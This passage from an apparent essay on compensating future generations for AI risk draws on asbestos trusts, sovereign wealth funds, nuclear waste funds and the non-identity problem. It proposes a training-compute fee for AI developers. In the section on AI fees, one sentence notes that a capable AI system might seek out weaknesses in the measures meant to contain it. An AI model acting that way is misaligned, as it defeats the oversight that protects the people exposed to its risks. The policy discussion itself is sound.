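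The judge compared how a future child of James's would fare under the old and new terms, and did not need to ask which child this would be. A change in the family's finances could affect when James had another child, and so who that child was. The comparison treats "James's next child" as a role, as Caspar Hare does, and works well for deciding whether to approve a change. It leaves open whether a particular child could complain if the judge was wrong.

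American courts often appoint a guardian ad litem, usually a lawyer, to represent someone who can't represent herself in a particular case. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that more than thirty states have adopted in some form, also allows cheaper arrangements. A parent can usually represent an unborn child, as can another beneficiary with a substantially identical interest, if there is no conflict of interest. If nobody suitable is available, the court can appoint a representative.

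These arrangements rest on the assumption that the living and the unborn have much the same interests. This is often true in a family, and the Code even lets an appointed representative consider the general benefit to living family members, but it is rarely true of a fund for later generations. If the trustees propose in 2050 to spend half the fund on people already alive, every living beneficiary has a reason to agree, while someone conceived in 2090 has a reason to object. A court would need to appoint someone to act only for people not yet conceived.

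### Asbestos and the people who were not yet ill

American asbestos trusts are the closest existing model for paying compensation to people who can't yet make a claim. Asbestos, a mineral once used for insulation, can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after someone breathes in the fibres. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives estimates that between 27 million and 100 million Americans had been exposed. By then, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos claims.

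A company in this position could not know how much it owed, because most of the people it would have to pay did not know they were going to fall ill. If it paid the first claimants in full, it might have nothing left for the rest. In 1994 Congress added section 524(g) to the bankruptcy code to deal with this. The process works as follows:

1. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it.
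2. The company and its creditors agree on a plan to create a trust, and at least 75% of the voting asbestos claimants must approve it.
3. A court confirms the plan and orders everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, now or later, to claim from the trust instead.
4. The company hands over assets to the trust and carries on in business without its asbestos debts.
5. The trust pays people as they fall ill, and must be able to treat similar present and future claims in much the same way.

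*Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* explains that the statute calls future claims "demands" because the people concerned have no "claims" when the company goes bankrupt. The court must appoint a future claimants' representative to negotiate for these people while the parties draw up the plan. Once the trust is running, the trustees generally need consent for major changes from both the representative and a committee for people who are already ill.

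The committee has some advantages over the representative because its members can consult real clients, whereas people who will fall ill in twenty years cannot hire a lawyer, dismiss a bad one or read the accounts. A 2010 study by the research organisation RAND of the 26 largest active trusts found that one law firm held positions at 15 of them and that, among the firms that appeared most often, most represented injured claimants.

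The trusts pay out money fairly cheaply. About 95% of 2008 spending at the trusts RAND studied went to claimants, including what they then paid their own lawyers. An earlier estimate for the ordinary courts put the share at 69% of what defendants and insurers had spent. RAND's figure for the trusts leaves out the cost of the negotiations that set them up.

### The Manville trust runs short

Few asbestos trusts have enough to pay everyone in full. Trustees therefore estimate how many people will claim and set a payment percentage, the share of each claim's value that the trust can afford to pay. RAND found percentages ranging from 1.1% to 100%, with a median of 25%.

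The first of these trusts, on which Congress modelled section 524(g), shows how badly such estimates can go wrong. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982, and its trust opened in 1988 with $2.2 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trust Proposes Settling Asbestos Claims at 10% of Value* (1994), the planners expected no more than 100,000 claims over three decades. Within six years the trust had paid 30,000 people more than $1 billion, an average of over $33,000 each. By then it had received another 200,000 claims, worth $5 billion to $6 billion, and estimated that 300,000 more might follow.

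If the trust had divided its original $2.2 billion equally among all 530,000 people, each would have received about $4,150. Instead, early claimants had received almost half of the money, and the trust proposed to pay the others 10% of what their claims were worth.

In 2002 the trust revised its payment process again, with the agreement of the claimants' lawyers and the representative of future claimants (S.D.N.Y., *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, 2002). Drugwatch, a consumer website, lists the trust's 2025 payment percentage as 5.1%. The law firm Motley Rice, which has members in an advisory position on the trust, reports in *Johns Manville & Asbestos* that the trust has paid more than $5 billion to over a million claimants and settled 13,572 claims in 2024 for about $49.5 million. The 2024 settlements averaged about $3,650 per claim, roughly a ninth of the early average.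 Some of the difference may reflect less serious illnesses, since RAND found that trusts paid about ten times as much for cancers as for other diseases.

A cut in the percentage reduces payments to people who have not been paid yet. At the Celotex Trust (2023), a claimant who asks for an individual assessment receives whatever percentage applies on the day of payment, so people with equally serious illnesses can receive different amounts. According to GAO, trusts generally send earlier claimants an extra payment when the percentage goes up. Recovering money from them when it goes down would be much harder, since many will have spent it or died. Trustees who want to treat everyone equally should therefore start with a low percentage and raise it if fewer people fall ill than they feared.

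The Manville planners at least knew what asbestos does to the lungs and roughly how many people had worked with it. The trustees of an AI compensation fund might not know what kind of injury to expect or how many people would suffer it, so they would have even more reason to be cautious at first.

Asbestos trusts differ from a fund for Mira because most of their future claimants were already alive when the trusts were set up. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland, people sued a company about sixteen years after a court had confirmed its bankruptcy plan, saying they had breathed in asbestos between 8 and 27 years before the company went bankrupt. The court held that the law barred their claims. These people were "future" claimants only in the sense that they had not yet sued. The non-identity problem did not arise because they were alive when they were exposed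 and would have been healthier without the exposure.

The trusts also pay for illness rather than exposure. A man who spent thirty years in a dusty shipyard and never fell ill usually receives nothing. A similar AI fund could pay Mira for her scarred lungs, but it would not pay her or the girl in Azerbaijan for a danger that had passed without hurting them.

### Norway's savings and Alaska's dividend

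Governments have created much larger funds for people not yet born. Norway puts the state's revenue from oil and gas into its Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996. The law governing the fund states that this wealth should benefit both current and future generations. Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule of spending, on average, only what they expect the fund to earn after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule allows them to spend more in a recession.

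In 2025 the fund passed 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion. At 3%, that allows the government to spend 600 billion kroner a year, roughly $10,700 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The money goes into the national budget alongside taxes, not to individuals. A girl born in Oslo in 2060 will benefit only if the governments of her lifetime spend it on things she needs. She can't claim a share in court, because Norwegian law does not allow anyone to sue the fund.

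Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but not spend it, and since 1982 it has paid residents an annual dividend from the earnings. Residents generally qualify after a full calendar year in the state, but a baby born there during the year can qualify for the next year's dividend. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 each for roughly 600,000 people.

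The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. A 2018 law limits what the legislature can take out each year to a percentage, currently 5%, of the fund's average value over five years. Alaska is relying on higher returns than Norway does. If the fund earned only 3% a year after inflation and the state always took out 5%, its real value would fall by half in about 35 years.

The constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, because falling oil prices had left the state short of money. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them the following year, holding that the legislature must approve each dividend like any other spending and that the governor can veto it.

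In both places, living voters control the money through their representatives, and later people depend on those voters' restraint. Norwegians have so far shown a good deal of it. But the developer's trust would give the children in Mira's town a share they could go to court to protect, and neither fund gives that to a person born in 2060.

### How large would the fund have to be?

Norway's fund is very large for 5.6 million people but would be small if shared by the whole world. A $2 trillion fund that earned 3% a year and paid out all its earnings to ten billion people would give each person $6 a year. A $100 billion fund would give each person 30 cents a year.

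The required fund is the total paid each year divided by 0.03. Giving ten billion people $100 a year each would take $1 trillion a year, which requires a fund of about $33 trillion. The table compares such funds with 2017 world output of $81 trillion.

| Yearly payment to each of ten billion people | Fund needed at 3% | Compared with world output in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $100 billion | 0.1% |
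| $6 | $2 trillion (Norway's fund) | 2.5% |
| $100 | $33 trillion | 41% |
| $1,000 (Alaska's dividend in 2025) | $333 trillion | 4 times |
| $40,000 (the basic income that Bostrom and colleagues describe) | $13,300 trillion | 165 times |

Letting the fund grow would help, but only over a very long time. If the trustees of the $100 billion fund reinvested everything, they would have $4 trillion after 125 years, enough to pay ten billion people $12 a year. They would need almost 200 years to reach $33 trillion. Everyone who died in the meantime would receive nothing, including everyone who lived through the danger.

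These payments also assume that the population stays the same and that it is acceptable for the money to matter less as people grow richer. If incomes grew by 2% a year and the trustees wanted payments to keep pace, they would have to reinvest most of the 3% return and pay out about 1% of the fund. The $100 billion fund would then start by paying each person 10 cents instead of 30.

A fund can do much more if it pays fewer people. The trustees would need $667 billion, a third of what Norway has saved, to bring ten million people up to a decent minimum at a cost of $20 billion a year.

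Compensation for danger has a further advantage over a permanent income, because the number of claimants is limited. Suppose two billion children are born during the danger, and the developer owes each $2,000 at age 18. This is a high estimate, because children born late in the danger would be owed less. The payments fall due on average about 25 years after 2027. They total $4 trillion, but at a 3% annual return the developer would need to set aside only about $1.9 trillion in 2027. The trustees could pay the last child before 2060 and close the fund.

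No developer could easily find $1.9 trillion at the start of a risky project. Under Section 524(g), an asbestos trust must receive some of its funding in the company's own securities and must be able, in certain circumstances, to own a majority of the company's voting shares. An AI developer could likewise give a trust shares instead of cash in 2027. If the company later made trillions, the beneficiaries would share in the gains. If its systems caused a catastrophe that also destroyed the company, the shares would be worthless, so the trust would also need some safer assets or insurance.

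### What does a trust change about non-identity?

Suppose the $10 million that the developer gave to trustees in 2028 just keeps pace with inflation, and a thousand children are born in Mira's town between 2030 and 2035, so each is due $10,000 in 2050. In 2040, when Mira is at primary school, the trustees secretly lend all the money to the developer, which loses it. If the trustees had left the money alone, the same girl would have turned 18 and later received $10,000.

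This is an ordinary loss, and explaining it requires no special account of harm. Her existence doesn't depend on what the trustees did in 2040, so they can't reply that she is lucky to be alive. She would have a complaint even if she owed her existence to the developer's fast route or to the creation of the trust, just as a man who exists only because his parents met at a bank can still complain if the bank steals his savings.

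The case is harder if the trustees take the money in 2029, before Mira's parents conceive her. Suppose the town finds out, and Mira's future father loses his job at the bank that held the account because of the scandal. He meets her mother at his new office. Without the theft, Mira would not have existed, so on the counterfactual account the theft did not leave her worse off.

But trustees who take a trust's money must put it back, even after they have spent it. In 2033 Mira exists and fits the description in the trust. If they repaid the money then, she would receive $10,000 in 2050. If they don't, they leave her worse off than if they had. She can therefore complain that they failed to restore the fund, even if she can't complain about the original theft.

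A gap in George Sher and Bernard Boxill's argument about unpaid reparations is that the wrongdoer owed the money to the parents, not the child. The trust closes this gap because the trustees owe the money to the fund, which belongs in equity to the children the trust describes.

The trust also protects Mira's share if poorer people need the money more. A developer with only a duty of beneficence should give the money to those people, but the trustees can't, because they hold it for Mira.

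These rights protect people regardless of why the fund exists. A woman can leave £1 million in trust for her first great-great-grandchild. Nobody thinks the child had a claim to the money before she signed her will, but once the trust takes effect, a trustee who steals it wrongs the child who should have received it. The developer could likewise name Mira's brother as a beneficiary. He was never in danger, and the developer owed him no compensation, but he would then have as good a claim against the trustees as Mira.

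So trust law can't settle whether the developer owed Mira anything for taking the fast route. If the developer had spent the $10 million on new offices in 2028, she would have had no trustee to sue and would have to rely on one of the arguments about harm, rights or justification. Calling the money "compensation" in the trust's documents would not show that the developer owed it to her.

The reason for the fund matters again if it runs short. Someone with a $100,000 asbestos claim who receives $5,100 from the Manville trust has still lost the other $94,900, and she can reasonably feel that she has not been fully compensated, even though she can no longer sue the company. If honest trustees make a bad investment and the £1 million shrinks to £51,000, the great-great-grandchild may be disappointed, but nobody owes her the rest. Mira's position in 2050 would be like the asbestos claimant's if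 the developer had wronged or harmed her, and like the great-great-grandchild's if it had only been generous.

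## What do nuclear waste funds show about paying for long-lived risk?

Nuclear waste is a closer match than asbestos for a danger that might outlast everyone who profited from it, since an asbestos trust can expect to pay its last claimant within a few decades. People use electricity as soon as it is generated, but the spent fuel must stay isolated from the environment for up to a million years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Parfit built his Risky Policy around a danger of this kind, and governments have had to decide who should pay for actual nuclear waste. *The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Pronskikh, 2024) counts thirty-one countries with nuclear power plants. Many of them make power companies pay into a fund while the reactors are still earning money.

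### America's tenth of a cent

The US Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act in December 1982. In the Act's findings, Congress called for precautions to protect health and the environment "for this or future generations" (U.S. Code, 2020). Power companies would pay a fee, and in return the federal government would start taking their spent fuel in January 1998 and bury it. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Fund* section sets the fee at a tenth of a cent (1.0 mil) per kilowatt-hour, so a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity in a year would contribute $10.

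Cawley (2015) told a House committee that the fee raised about $750 million a year. American reactors produce about 2,200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, so the fee came to roughly $340,000 a tonne. The energy secretary had to check regularly that the fee would cover the cost of disposal, but Cawley (2009) noted that the department had not raised the fee since 1983. By 2014, inflation had cut the fee's value by more than half.

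In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only candidate for a nuclear waste repository. Nevada objected, the Obama administration halted the project, and Congress has approved no new money for it since the 2010 budget. Power companies kept paying a fee for the repository even though nobody was building it, and in 2011 they and state regulators went to court to stop the fee (Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, 2026).

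Utility regulators won their challenge to the federal nuclear waste fee in 2013. The energy department had told the court that after paying for disposal, the fund might end up anywhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus. Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless". The court ordered the department to propose a fee of zero until it followed the existing law or Congress passed a new plan. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014.

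The government had warned that suspending the fee could shift the cost to future customers. Silberman replied that any change to the fee raises questions of "intergenerational equity", and that the companies would still have to pay for disposal eventually, but by then they will have different customers. Since 2014 American reactors have produced about 26,000 tonnes of spent fuel, more than a quarter of the country's 99,000 tonnes. The people who used the electricity from that fuel have paid no fee for its disposal. If the fund's interest does not cover the cost, other people will have to pay it.

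The fund has nevertheless kept growing. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, it held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025. Power companies had paid in $21.8 billion, and investment income had added $37.3 billion. The government had spent $11.5 billion since 1983, including $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain and other work towards a first repository. In the 2025 financial year, the fund earned $1.9 billion and the programme spent $22 million, about 1% of that. The Department of Energy (2025) asked for $12 million for 2026 to oversee the fund, including money for security at the unused Yucca Mountain site.

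Because the government missed the 1998 deadline, power companies have had to store the fuel themselves and have sued for the cost. According to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the government has paid $12.2 billion in damages so far and expects to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. The money comes from a Treasury account for claims against the government, so taxpayers bear the cost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the department could not use the waste fund, since the companies would then be paying their own damages. The total bill will probably be about as large as the fund. These payments cover the companies' storage costs and do not compensate people who live near the waste.

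The country still has no repository. In January 2026 the department invited states to host nuclear sites that could include storage and disposal. The Congressional Research Service reports that twenty-six states applied and that Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah became finalists in July.

### What other countries have built

Brookings' *The enduring dilemma of managing American high-level nuclear waste* (2025) contrasts this stalemate with Canada and other Western countries, where governments have won more public support for permanent sites. Finland and Sweden have made the most progress.

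| Country | Who pays | Who controls the money | What exists for spent fuel by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Power companies, though the fee has been zero since 2014 | Congress, which must approve spending | Storage, mostly at power plants |
| Sweden | Reactor owners, through fees that the government resets every three years | A separate government agency | Central storage, and early construction work on a repository at Forsmark |
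| Finland | Reactor owners, who must keep the fund in line with the cost of the remaining work | A state fund, which can lend some of the money back to them against security | Repository tunnels and a plant for sealing fuel in canisters at Olkiluoto |
| Germany | Reactor owners, mainly through payments in 2017 | A public foundation | Temporary storage, with no site chosen for a repository |

In Sweden and Finland, the companies that produced the waste also have to build the repository, through firms they jointly own. Posiva, the Finnish firm, has tunnels more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock and has tested its equipment without spent fuel. At the start of 2026 it was still waiting for an operating licence. SKB, the Swedish firm, began construction work at Forsmark in January 2025 and expects to bury its first fuel there in the late 2030s. Swedish reactor owners must also provide guarantees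 in case their fees are too low.

Until 2017, German nuclear companies kept the money for waste disposal in their own accounts. That year they paid about €24 billion to a public foundation, including a premium of about 35%, and in return the state accepted the risk that storage and disposal would cost more than expected. In 2022, the federal company looking for a disposal site said the search might last until at least 2046, fifteen years past the original target. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, so if the money runs short in 2080, most of the taxpayers who make up the difference will never have used electricity from a German reactor.

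Sweden's arrangement protects later taxpayers better than Germany's because its government can raise the fee when the estimated cost rises, though this depends on reactors still running or their owners still being solvent. Germany's arrangement protects taxpayers if power companies go bankrupt, but not if the cost estimate was too low.

The American fund shows that collecting money and keeping it from other uses may not be enough. The government has invested the money in Treasury bonds. Before it can be spent, Congress has to approve the spending and the Treasury has to find the cash. In January 2026, according to Nuclear News, a group of experts that included a former head of the nuclear regulator recommended that a corporation led by reactor owners take over managing the waste. That would bring the United States closer to the Swedish and Finnish model.

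### Containing waste is not compensating people

All these funds pay to keep radiation away from people. They buy storage casks, copper canisters and tunnels, but set nothing aside to compensate people in the distant future if a repository leaks. Someone harmed by water from a well near Forsmark in the year 5000 would have no fund to claim from.

It is hard to see how a fund could compensate people thousands of years from now. Pronskikh writes that if earlier generations fail to leave later ones enough resources and a safe environment, it is unclear what compensation they could offer or how anyone could collect it. The usual calculations of investment growth also stop making sense over such long periods. At 3% a year, one dollar would grow in about 6,200 years to more dollars than there are atoms in the observable universe. A waste canister buried in solid rock might last that long, but no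 bank, currency or state has.

Governments and companies sometimes pay communities that agree to host waste, but the money goes to people alive at the time. Under American law, a state can receive $10 million a year before a repository receives its first fuel and $20 million a year afterwards if it gives up its right to object. The payments stop when the repository closes, while almost all of the million years remain. Nevada never accepted such an agreement.

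Two Swedish towns competed to host a nuclear waste repository. In 2009 the waste company SKB and its owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the towns, with three quarters going to Oskarshamn, which was not chosen. The money made up for jobs and business that Oskarshamn would not get. It can't have been a payment for danger, since the town without the repository received more.

Containing waste largely avoids the non-identity problem that compensation raises. As in the Risky Policy, the choice of site affects who is born nearby, so the victims of a leak in the year 3000 would have difficulty claiming that the choice made them worse off. But an engineer deciding how thick to make a canister only needs to know how much radiation might reach whoever lives there.

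The philosopher Behnam Taebi argues that we owe it to later generations to use less uranium and recycle spent fuel. Citing the non-identity problem, Pronskikh objects that conserving resources would change people's lives so much that different people would be born. But this objection would count equally against any containment programme large enough to affect who is born, and hardly anyone would call such a programme pointless. Pronskikh's stronger objection is that recycling generally increases the danger from transport, accidents and plutonium theft, so it would protect later people by exposing people alive now to greater risk.

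### The tribunal that ran out of money

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it paid $150 million into a fund and the islanders gave up their other claims. The Marshall Islands set up the Nuclear Claims Tribunal to compensate people for radiation. The tribunal began work in 1988 and had $45.75 million of the fund's proceeds for its awards.

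Anyone who had been in the islands during the tests and developed a disease on the tribunal's list could receive a fixed sum of up to $125,000 without proving that radiation had caused it. The list included severe mental disability in children born between May and September 1954 whose mothers had been on Rongelap or Utirik in March 1954, when fallout from the largest test reached them. These children had already been conceived, so they would have existed without the test, and their claims did not raise the non-identity problem.

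The tribunal also awarded about $2.3 billion to the communities of four atolls for damage to their land. Bikini's share was $563 million, made up of $278 million for lost use of the land, $251 million to restore it and $34 million for hardship. As with Waikato-Tainui, the claim belonged to the community, so a Bikinian born in 1990 could benefit from it.

By about 2010 the money had run out. People with illnesses had received roughly four fifths of what the tribunal had awarded them. The communities had received less than $4 million for their land, or under a fifth of a cent for each dollar awarded. Bikini and Enewetak sued for the rest in American courts, which dismissed the lawsuits.

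The agreement fixed the sum before anyone had added up the damage. It let the islanders ask Congress for more if circumstances changed, and they asked in 2000, but Congress did not pay the awards. The top-up clause in the Waikato settlement worked better because it entitled the tribes to more money.

Compensation also overlapped with containment, since nearly half of Bikini's award was for restoring the land. The tribunal based the cost on an American clean-up standard that limits a person's extra radiation dose to 15 millirem a year. Without a clean-up, people who returned would have been exposed to more radiation than that standard allowed, however much money they had.

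### Undue burdens and a million years

The 1997 Joint Convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste requires countries to "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations". They must also try not to cause foreseeable effects on later generations greater than those they allow for the present one. Neither rule requires a government to compare a particular person's life with how it would otherwise have gone. But the Convention doesn't give later people a right to payment, and governments have considerable discretion in interpreting "aim" and "undue".

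People disagree about which burdens are undue. Sealing a repository spares later generations the cost of guarding it, but makes it harder for them to remove the fuel if they find a better use or a safer treatment. Keeping the fuel near the surface leaves them that choice, but they must then guard it and live with the danger. American rules for Yucca Mountain compromise by requiring operators to be able to retrieve the waste for at least fifty years after they start putting it in.

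The US Environmental Protection Agency also had to decide how long a repository must protect people. In 2001 it limited radiation doses from the Yucca Mountain repository for 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down that cut-off in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest doses might come much later. In 2008 the agency extended the standard to a million years. The repository may expose a person to no more than 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year.

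The standard describes a hypothetical person who lives where contamination in the groundwater would be greatest, drinks two litres of that water a day and eats like the people who now live in the nearby Amargosa Valley. Like Hare's comparison, the rule therefore protects whoever happens to fill a role.

However, it doesn't protect everyone equally, because someone living 12,000 years from now could receive nearly seven times the dose allowed for someone living 5,000 years from now. The agency pointed out that predictions become less certain over such long periods. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt a calculated dose, but the same dose would be just as harmful to whoever received it. The later limit is no higher than the general American limit for members of the public today, so it arguably meets the Convention's test. The nuclear regulator's staff concluded that Yucca Mountain would meet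 all the applicable standards.

### Could AI developers pay a similar fee?

A government could use a similar arrangement for AI. Suppose it charged developers 2% of what they spend on computing power to train large systems. A developer planning to spend $5 billion in 2027 would have to pay $100 million before it starts, when nobody knows whether developing AI quickly will end well. The money would go into a fund that, like a trust, would remain if the developer went bankrupt.

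Choosing a unit to charge for is harder with AI than with nuclear power. A kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity leaves behind a fairly predictable amount of spent fuel. Two AI systems might need the same computing power even though one forecasts rain and the other can help people design viruses. The government could charge more for the dangerous system, but it would need a reliable test of how dangerous each system is. A flat fee would give developers no reason to take more care.

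Nuclear regulators can rely on measurements that have no equivalent for AI. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and instruments can measure the dose of radiation that reaches a person. Engineers also know broadly what to do with spent fuel, even where politicians can't agree on a site. Money for AI safety would have to pay for research that might fail, as well as for testing and monitoring. A capable AI system might also look for weaknesses in the measures meant to contain it, a risk that spent fuel doesn't pose.

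The US Congress required the nuclear waste fee to match the cost of disposal, so when the Department of Energy could not produce a usable estimate of that cost, a court made it stop charging. An estimate of what it would cost to make AI safe could easily be as vague. A law on AI should therefore set a minimum fee that continues until the government has a better estimate, so that developers don't pay less because the danger is poorly understood.

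An AI safety fund would also need to spend its money faster. In 42 years the American government has spent only about 18% of the nuclear waste fund's total income. The delay has been expensive but not disastrous, because spent fuel can wait in steel and concrete casks for decades. If the dangerous period for AI ended in 2040, a fund that had spent 18% of its income by then would have been nearly useless. The law should stop the government from spending the money on other things, such as roads, and make somebody responsible for spending it on safety in time.

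Jones's cautious estimate of the AI safety spending that might be justified is 1.8% of output. In the United States, that would be about $500 billion a year, roughly 700 times what the nuclear fee raised each year.

### Should the money buy safety or go to people?

Nuclear waste funds are a much stronger precedent for paying to protect people born long after the danger begins than for compensating them. Several countries collect money to contain waste for thousands of years, but none has a fund to compensate people in the year 3000. Spending on safety doesn't depend on a bank or government surviving until then, and people alive now can check the work.

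Even for people alive today, spending money on safety would probably do more good than handing it out as compensation. If a developer paid $1 billion and the government divided it among the ten billion people exposed to the danger, each would receive ten cents. If a life is valued at $1 million, cutting a person's risk of death by one in ten million is also worth ten cents. Spending the $1 billion on safety would therefore be better for them if it reduced everyone's risk by more than one in ten million, which is a very small reduction. If all of it went on research that achieved nothing, they would have been better off with the ten cents.

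The precedent is a much weaker reason not to pay people whom AI has already injured, because nuclear law requires compensation as well as containment. American reactor owners must carry insurance, and after a serious accident they must contribute to a joint pool, which brings the total available to victims to roughly $16 billion. People injured in an accident can claim from this money even if the reactor's owner has already paid for waste disposal. An AI law could likewise require developers both to pay for safety and to insure against injuries such as Mira's scarred lungs.

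Even if nobody is injured, the developer may owe something for the risk itself. Spending on safety would reduce such a debt only as far as it reduced the risk. If the developer cut Mira's risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would owe her about a quarter less, but it would still owe her for the remaining 1.5%.
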